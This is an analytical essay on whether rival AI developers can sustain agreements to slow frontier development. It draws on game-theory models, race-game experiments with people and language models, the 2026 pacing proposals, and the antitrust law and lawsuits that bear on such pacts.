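The stake does not restrain the company that issued the shares, whose threshold stays at 0.5. Anthropic has no reported stake in Google or Amazon, so neither gains this protection against Anthropic. A small stake also doesn't make the holder a neutral supplier, because Google keeps all the profit on a Gemini customer but only part of the profit on a Claude customer.

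Investors can link rivals too. Some of OpenAI's largest investors have also put money into Anthropic, according to Mint's *How OpenAI lost its AI crown*. An investor with equal shares in both doesn't mind when a customer switches from ChatGPT to Claude at the same price, and would prefer they avoid a price war. Such an investor has little say over either company's compute, though, and the same article describes OpenAI's sales staff offering discounts to win back business customers.

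### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised something close to a merger without a purchase. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

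The promise was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, but the company seems to have moved away from it. Altman's principles, published on 26 April, contain no such commitment. He expects only periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI hasn't announced that it withdrew the Charter, so the Charter's formal status is unclear. The promise also conflicts with the new principles, because helping the leader would concentrate power in one project, which Altman now says OpenAI will resist.

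The promise was weak from the start, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close to AGI and shared its values, and no rival had signed anything that it could take to court. The promise was also easy to keep in 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit research group with few customers to lose. OpenAI has since filed to sell shares to the public. Mint reports that Anthropic has overtaken it in revenue growth and valuation, and OpenAI has responded by releasing coding models and cutting prices. A rival's commercial lead doesn't trigger the promise in the Charter, but a company competing this hard for coding customers would lose far more by giving up the race for AGI than OpenAI would have in 2018.

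## When does it pay a developer to cheat?

OpenAI's Charter would have had the company stop competing altogether. The 2026 proposals are for *pacing*, a milder step in which developers deliberately slow the advance of their models' capabilities.

Agreements to slow AI development are the hardest to keep because rivals can't see a model that a developer has trained but not released, whereas a company that rents out chips can count them. A firm that cheats on a shared cluster also loses access to it, while a developer that trains in secret during a slowdown may still be ahead after the slowdown ends.

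### Five factors and five numbers

In 2019, Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, listed five factors that help companies keep to safe development. Each factor corresponds to one number in a simple game. The table uses the running example, in which a firm whose partner cheats earns 2.

| Factor | Number in the running example | Meaning when developers agree to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p, the chance that the partner keeps the deal | Confidence that rivals really have slowed |
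| Large shared gain | 10 each if both keep the deal | Profits while safety research keeps up |
| Low exposure | 2 for a firm whose partner cheats | What an honest developer has left after a faster one takes its customers |
| Small advantage from cheating | 14 | The lead won by a secret training run |
| Large shared loss | 6 each if both cheat | An open race, with its dangers |

Trust makes no difference in a one-off deal with these numbers, but it does if penalties cut the reward for cheating from 14 to 9. A firm then keeps the deal if

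10p + 2(1 − p) ≥ 9p + 6(1 − p)

which means p ≥ 0.8. If an honest firm could also limit its losses, so that it earned 5 instead of 2 when its partner cheated, a p of 0.5 would be enough. Askell and colleagues add that trust tends to spiral. A company that visibly trusts another gives it a reason to trust back, and suspicion spreads the same way.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply a game of this kind to two countries. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between normal development and faster development with less attention to risk. The countries are more likely to race when the benefit of being first exceeds the danger they perceive, even if both would be better off slowing down together. But because each chooses only once, neither can react to what the other does.

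### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that observe and respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is its total progress so far, measured in years of work at full speed. Safety research and institutions can handle AI up to a safety threshold, which rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more advanced firm is above it, both face the same risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

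A firm's profit rises at rate a as its own capability grows and falls at rate b as its rival's capability grows. Because a is larger than b, both firms' profits grow when they advance at the same pace.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a − b a year. If both pace, which here means moving at the speed of safety, their profits grow at g(a − b) and they run no risk. A profit of 1 a year that grows at rate n is worth 1/(r − n) today, where r is the yearly discount rate. A constant yearly risk of disaster, λ, lowers that value just as extra discounting would, because next year's profit arrives only if no disaster comes first. So the two plans are worth

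pacing: 1 / (r − g(a − b))

racing: 1 / (r + λ − (a − b))

Pacing is worth at least as much when r − g(a − b) ≤ r + λ − (a − b), which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

With invented values of a = 0.10, b = 0.06 and g = 0.5, profits grow by 4% a year if both developers race and 2% if both pace. Racing is worth the danger only if the yearly risk is below 0.5 × 0.04 = 2%.

The discount rate no longer affects the choice between racing and pacing, although patience was decisive in the basic repeated game. The extra growth and extra risk from racing both build up at a steady rate, so patient and impatient firms weigh them the same way. But if the risk rises as firms move further above the threshold, more patient firms have more reason to pace.

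The table uses a discount rate of 10% and measures values in years of current profit.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 3% | 12.5 | 11.1 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 12.5 | 8.3 | Pacing only |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two profit-maximising firms would still race if the risk of disaster were 1% a year, or about 18% over 20 years. The model includes only the firms' own lost profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would start pacing at a lower level of risk.

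### Why racing survives at 3%

At 3% both firms would earn more if both paced, but racing can still last because the cutoff at which a firm is tempted to race is different. If the firms are level and one slows down alone, it doesn't reduce the danger, because its rival goes above the threshold anyway. Only a firm that is ahead can lower the risk by itself.

Suppose the leader is on the threshold and its rival, somewhat behind, will race whatever happens. Racing instead of keeping to the threshold adds (1 − g)a = 5% a year to the leader's profit growth. The rival's progress hurts the leader's profits equally whether or not the leader races, so the leader races unless the yearly risk is above 5%. If both firms slow down together, each gives up the same 5% but gets back (1 − g)b = 3%, because its rival is also advancing more slowly. The net loss of 2% is the lower cutoff for the yearly risk.

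Between 2% and 5%, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, while the rival races throughout. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, only 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned had it never slowed. Slowing down would have paid off only if the rival had responded by pacing.

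In this version, a firm that breaks the deal gains no head start, because its rival sees the change at once and starts racing too. That removes the gap between 14 and 10 that tempted firms in the running example. Pacing can then last whenever both firms do better by pacing than by racing, as long as each expects any departure to start a race.

The firms' starting point also matters. If they are already above the threshold, cooperating means pausing until safety catches up, while their profits stand still and the danger continues. With the numbers above, evenly matched firms would wait up to about 2.6 years at a risk of 3%, and up to 6.9 years at 6%. If the wait is longer, they race.

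Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cutoffs fall from 2% and 5% to 1% and 2.5%. Higher commercial stakes make it harder. If a and b are ten times as large, the cutoffs are 20% and 50%. A year of progress probably changes an AI developer's profits by far more than 10%, so the 2% in the example is likely much too low for real developers. Growth that fast can't go on forever, though, and Fudenberg and Koh assume a discount rate above a − b, which would be more than 40% a year in the tenfold case.

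Firms can also cooperate in unsafe ways. Fudenberg and Koh find cases where two firms both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

Their model concerns speed. It contains no chips, rent or shared cluster, so the cutoffs don't tell us whether a compute lease will last.

### What a hidden model is worth

Developers use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, and that this progress earns profits and creates danger only when it becomes public. A firm that cheats can then race for the whole lag before its rival responds, and it keeps a lead of L(1 − g) afterwards.

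For a constant risk, the value of cheating works out at

1/k + e^(−kL) × (1/m − 1/k)

where k = r + λ − a + gb applies while the rival is still pacing, and m = r + λ − a + b applies once it races. At a risk of 3%, k is 0.06 and m is 0.09. With no lag, cheating is worth 11.1 years of profit, the same as open racing. If nobody ever found out, it would be worth 16.7. It overtakes the 12.5 from pacing when the lag reaches 4.8 years.

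| Yearly risk | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 2.1% | 5 months |
| 2.5% | 2.2 years |
| 3% | 4.8 years |
| 4% | 12.5 years |
| 5% or more | Any length |

Most of these lags are far longer than a developer would keep a model secret, so in this example secrecy breaks pacing only when the risk is close to the lower cutoff. But if every yearly rate were ten times as large, the 4.8 years would shrink to under six months, and a developer might well hide a model for that long.

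Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to show one another their internal progress. They suggest doing this through evaluators who work inside the companies, such as staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In October 2026 Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access much like its own employees'. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but it can ask them to delay publication, which would bring back part of the lag.

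Other industries have inspected themselves with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties.

### How much of the race is about the prize?

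In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep selling as long as no disaster occurs. In Gan's, developers compete for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives first, and Gan asks how much of their speed the prize explains.

With three developers at full speed, Gan's model gives a 75% probability of catastrophe, and one more month of delay would lower that to about 73%. This reduction is large compared with what a developer loses by getting its money a month later, since developers in the model discount money by only 0.25% a month. Each developer counts only a third of the risk its own speed adds, which triples the reduction it needs before it will wait. A developer with no prize to win would therefore wait a month for a reduction of 0.75%, in the units Gan uses for accumulated risk. The actual reduction in those units is 8.3%, so the developer must be racing because of the prize.

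Removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a rule that binds everybody. When Gan removes the two causes in both orders and averages the results, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap. That share falls to 44% if full speed carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%.

Gan assumed that developers put half their compute into advancing capabilities and set the model's strength of competition to produce that share, rather than measuring how strongly the prize motivates them. If the period of rapid progress lasts less than about 13 months, or going at full speed carries less than about a 12% risk, no strength of competition produces that share.

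Gan also finds that one developer's restraint has much less effect than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Even a common slowdown has little effect when compute keeps growing. If all the developers halve the share of compute they spend on capabilities, the period of rapid progress lengthens only from 18 months to 22.

If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, developers delay open-source releases and keep some research private, and what they do release also reaches foreign rivals.

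### How long a pause can hold

Chips keep arriving during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the more a cheater can do. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how this affects an agreement between two countries, one of which is six months behind the other.

A leader that stops alone has more time before the follower catches up than its lead suggests. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but fewer of these remain as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. In a mutual pause, the leader has those 12 months to discover that the follower is cheating and respond. That time shrinks as the follower's compute grows, to 5.74 months after two years of pause.

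The leader needs closer monitoring to deter cheating when it has less time to respond. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the response time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. The other figures fit a rule that the monitoring needed doubles when the response time halves.

| Change to the agreement | Months that cooperation can last |
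|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matching safety research that each can verify | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 0 |

The AI Futures Project proposes a five-year pause between the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040. None of these changes alone keeps cooperation going that long.

The months are illustrative, because Gan assumes what the countries stand to gain, how the follower advances and how much time the follower would have if the leader cheated. The monitoring cost leaves out what a country risks by letting inspectors into its data centres. Developers would probably have less time than these countries, because several of them are close in both capability and compute. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

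### What people and language models do in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested similar incentives on people. They paired participants online as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points, 2.4 or 2 depending on the rival's choice, compared with 1 or 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

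Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner or tied player could lose everything. The chance of that was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict the choices either. The payoffs help to explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 9 + 50 = 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and collects 8 + 2.4 + 100 = 110.4 points. Even at the 90% maximum, one Unsafe round in nine carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the expected result is about 99 points,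 still well above 59.

Players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe had about 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. The evidence that falling behind made people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the estimate for race position was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect. Their players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt rivals and the public.

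Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models, with 60 players per model (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). People had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time over the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

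Individual people played in many different ways, while most models stuck to a narrow range. So a developer's choice of bargaining agent could determine how it behaves in a race. The models may not have understood the game, though. When Pham and colleagues tested one older model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Its choices also changed when they described the same game in different words. They didn't run this full test on the seven models in the table, and developers have since released stronger models.

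In longer games, human players have often cheated on their agreements. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams played the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly. When teams did reach one, the organisers asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with large research resources cheated. Agreements that teams drafted in a hurry near the end often collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict in the closing minutes.

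In almost every game, the organisers gave the team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team did.

These findings come from the organisers' recollections, and the game encouraged cheating by offering it as a secret option. The players also knew that the session would end, which encourages cheating near the end, just as a known final quarter does.

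### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September Anthropic had temporarily changed its own pace and promised to say more about how it would help others coordinate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the changes a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of one-off decisions.

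Later that month Dario Amodei published an essay, *We must pace the frontier*, arguing that developers should slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It doesn't limit the speed of development or set penalties, so Gan expects developers to race as fast as before. Audits could still push developers to do more safety work, but in Gan's model raising safety work's share of compute from 5% to 25% at every developer cuts the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%.

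Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The delay may matter more as a signal, because a slowdown between the two cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's model is worthwhile if it persuades rivals to slow down too.

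On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would move over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested *perplexity* as the measure. It shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

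Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer could then stay within the limit while pulling ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, progress that the measure never detects has an endless lag, so pacing would survive only above the higher cutoff, which is 5% in the example instead of 2%.

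Fudenberg and Koh cite two critics, the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. Chatbot subscribers have also sued over the companies' public support for a slowdown. It is reasonable to suspect the companies' motives, because a developer could favour pacing purely out of self-interest. In the example with a 3% risk, pacing raises each firm's value from 11.1 to 12.5 years of profit. But that gain comes entirely from avoiding the disaster, since the firms' profits grow more slowly than in a race.

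In that model, a firm that is behind also keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader waits. A rule that slowed every developer equally would instead keep the leader ahead. OpenAI's limits would in principle let smaller developers advance until they reached one of those limits. They would then have to prove that their safeguards were adequate, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up.

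## Does competition law let rivals make and enforce such deals?

If SpaceX switched off Anthropic's chips without the notice their contract requires, Anthropic could sue for its losses. But if OpenAI promised Anthropic to slow down and then secretly trained a new model, a lawsuit would probably fail. Courts won't enforce a contract that breaks competition law (antitrust law in the US), and a promise between rivals to hold back their products may well break it. Such a pact has to be self-enforcing, and the companies' own customers might sue them for making it.

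A compute lease usually carries little antitrust risk because it moves chips to a company that can do more with them, so the two companies together sell more. A side promise about clients can make the deal illegal. In the earlier example of a supplier and a customer that also compete, the supplier would have rented out its chips if it could have trusted the customer not to pursue some of the supplier's clients. But agreeing to divide up clients is one of the clearest antitrust offences, so the two companies would have to use a higher rent or a stake in the customer's earnings instead.

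### Illegal as such, or weighed by effects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so US courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide markets or limit output as illegal in themselves (*per se*), whatever good they might do. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

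A pact to slow AI development could count as a limit on output, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an article by the American law firm Holland & Knight. If a court saw it that way, the firm thinks a safety justification probably wouldn't save it. A judge would view an agreement to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently.

The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful.

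Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer can slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, and hope that others follow. US courts have long held that rivals who only watch and copy each other haven't made an agreement. In principle, two developers could therefore pace themselves legally in the way Fudenberg and Koh describe, each holding back because it expects the other to race if it doesn't. But in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people cooperated far more after a single conversation, and a plaintiff would look for a conversation about pace as evidence of an agreement.

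Holland & Knight notes that a company can let in outside evaluators without coordinating with any competitor, so developers can still make their progress more visible.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are seeking triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

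The subscribers suing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rely almost entirely on public evidence, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing on 12 September, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Sam Altman also agreed and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, and Demis Hassabis called the essay the right path. The subscribers treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They also allege that a working group of company representatives had been meeting regularly since July.

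Amodei had raised the legal problem himself, writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared the cooperation to airlines helping each other with safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

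The subscribers argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that OpenAI's decision to go ahead without a waiver shows intent. If a court accepts this argument, companies will have a reason to stop asking in public whether their cooperation is legal.

The subscribers argue that rivals aren't allowed to decide "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't claim that the safety fears are fake, and after the 1978 ruling they may not need to. They also cite Amodei's statement in an essay that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

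The case is weak on two points: whether there was an agreement, and whether it caused harm. Four executives can endorse the same idea without promising each other anything. The subscribers say they are paying the same price for models that will improve more slowly, but they concede that the products have not yet been affected. A court would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged pact.

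SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it from the rest of the case and take them to arbitration, which the subscribers opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). As of early October, the court had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

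In November, four non-profits filed a lawsuit with nearly the opposite aim. They asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If they won, a court order would require all five companies to stop, without any agreement among them that a subscriber could challenge.

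### What triple damages do to a pact

Customers who win an antitrust case collect three times what they lost. Suppose that in the running example the extra 4 that each firm earns per quarter from cooperating comes out of its customers' pockets. Let π be the chance that a court eventually makes the firm pay for any given quarter of the pact. The firm then expects to pay 3 × 4 × π = 12π per quarter. It owes this for the current quarter even if it cheats, because it was still in the pact. The lowest discount factor at which it keeps the deal becomes

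4 / (8 − 12π)

With single damages the 12 becomes a 4.

| Chance of having to pay | Discount factor needed, triple damages | Discount factor needed, single damages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.91 | 0.59 |

If the chance of having to pay triple damages is above one in three, the pact loses money even if nobody cheats. That is good for customers when the pact is a price cartel, but the same penalty applies to a pact that prevents a disaster. Damages cover only harm that occurred, so the firms bear the legal risk without getting credit for the disaster they prevented.

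### The guidance in force

The US has no general guidance in force on collaboration between competitors. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, issued guidelines in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, saying these relied on outdated policy statements. The guidelines had included a safe harbour for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market.

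Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal and now chairs the FTC, later said the decision "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, Stanley Woodward, a senior Justice Department official, said that any leading AI developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

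The agencies' narrower 2014 cybersecurity statement is still useful. In it, they said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes it as a good model for sharing warnings about attacks and weaknesses in AI models, but not for talks about release dates, training budgets or the pace of development. Most of the Frontier Model Forum's exchanges are of the first kind.

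Several think tanks have told the agencies what the new guidelines should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wants safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity, and the Mercatus Center wants the guidelines to cover joint data-centre projects. The International Center for Law & Economics proposes bringing back the 20% market-share limit, raising it to 25% for joint research, and adding a safe harbour for sharing training data. A market-share limit would help small developers that want to pool chips or data, but it would probably do little for the largest ones, because any two of them may well exceed it together.

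### Proposals to protect safety cooperation

In 2021, when few people expected developers to discuss a slowdown, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield asked in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology* how AI companies could structure their cooperation to comply with competition law without weakening it. They looked mainly at EU law.

Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, proposes changing US law. His paper *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists forms of cooperation that the fear of lawsuits may deter, from testing each other's models and reporting near misses to pooling compute for safety work, which would help smaller developers most. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Felstead suspects that legal caution may be why they tested only released ones.

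In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead proposes extending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts judge joint research by its effects and companies that lose a case can pay single damages instead of triple. The table above shows how much that could matter. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would have Congress include those that respond to a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review. He also suggests copying a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. If Congress does neither, the agencies could issue new guidelines, or developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives its view of a particular plan in advance.

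Felstead also finds a legal problem in OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a rival that was close to building AGI and start helping it. OpenAI can stop competing on its own without breaking Section 1. But the rival would presumably have to accept the help, and that would make the arrangement an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a smaller exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to copy their models. Based on the published description, it would not cover an agreement on the pace of AI development.

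### The case against an exemption

Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption seemed to be "moat digging", or trying to keep new competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. If leading developers jointly set the safety threshold for a type of model, they also influence when a smaller competitor may release one.

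Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, is sceptical for a different reason. He said that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement among AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special protection. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the Chamber's report, gives no count but says most of the experts opposed a formal exemption and saw value in guidance from the agencies. One said industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance. At least one was open to an exemption.

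The expert who expected Congress's rules to become obsolete also objected to any weighing of lost competition against safety. This expert argued that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to make that judgement, and that if they accept safety as an excuse for less competition, they could face pressure to accept other social goals too.

The Chamber's summary omits a drawback of guidance, which tells companies what the agencies will do but doesn't bind judges or private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who brought the September lawsuit. New guidelines might persuade a judge to weigh a pact's effects, but they couldn't stop anyone from suing. Guidance may be enough for sharing warnings, where the existing rules are already fairly favourable. It probably isn't enough for an agreement on pace, so developers that want to make one legally need a statute or a government order.

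### Mergers and money that comes with a cloud contract

After two developers merge, they can't violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act by coordinating, because a company can't conspire with itself. But they must first get the merger approved. The Clayton Act of 1914 bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and companies must notify US antitrust agencies before completing large ones.

The agencies begin by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding up the results. The resulting index is 10,000 for a monopoly. Under the guidelines they adopted in 2023, they presumed harm if a merger raised the index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. If two of three equal developers merged, the index would rise from about 3,300 to about 5,600.

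The companies could try to show that their savings would benefit customers. In the earlier example with three firms, their costs would have to fall by 30% just to keep the price from rising. Evidence that having fewer developers would make the race less reckless is harder to fit into this test, though the companies might argue that a safe model is a better product.

A minority stake may escape this kind of review. In 2024 and 2025, Britain's competition authority looked at Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, and decided that none of these deals qualified for a full merger investigation.

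Another worry about the stakes is that investors require developers to spend the money on the investors' own cloud services. FTC staff described such terms in a January 2025 report. To use invented numbers, if a cloud company pays 10 for shares worth 10, and the developer agrees to spend 10 on cloud services that cost the company 6 to supply, the company gets the shares for a net cost of 6. A smaller cloud company that can't afford to invest has to compete on price alone. The developer may also adapt its software to one supplier, which could then demand better terms because switching would be difficult.

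An outright ban on such terms might leave developers short of money and chips. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* points out that the companies that can afford to finance AI or supply its infrastructure already dominate technology markets. Courts generally judge terms between a supplier and its customer by their effects, so these terms are harder to challenge than a pact between rivals.

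ChatGPT users claimed that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge threw out their antitrust claim but wouldn't let Microsoft move the dispute to arbitration (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). Musk has also brought antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, and a court order in July made it more likely that a judge will consider them (Swift and Wilts 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). A similar case about Anthropic would be harder to make, because Anthropic buys compute from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX.

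### Could the government do the enforcing?

If Congress ordered every developer to slow down, the developers would need no agreement, so Section 1 would not apply. The government could also fine companies that cheated. In the running example, a fine of 4 cancels the gain from cheating if the regulator catches every cheat. The fine has to be 8 if the regulator catches half of them, and 40 if it catches one in ten. So the government would need either very large fines or inspectors who can find a secret training run.

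In September President Trump showed little interest in a slowdown and called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

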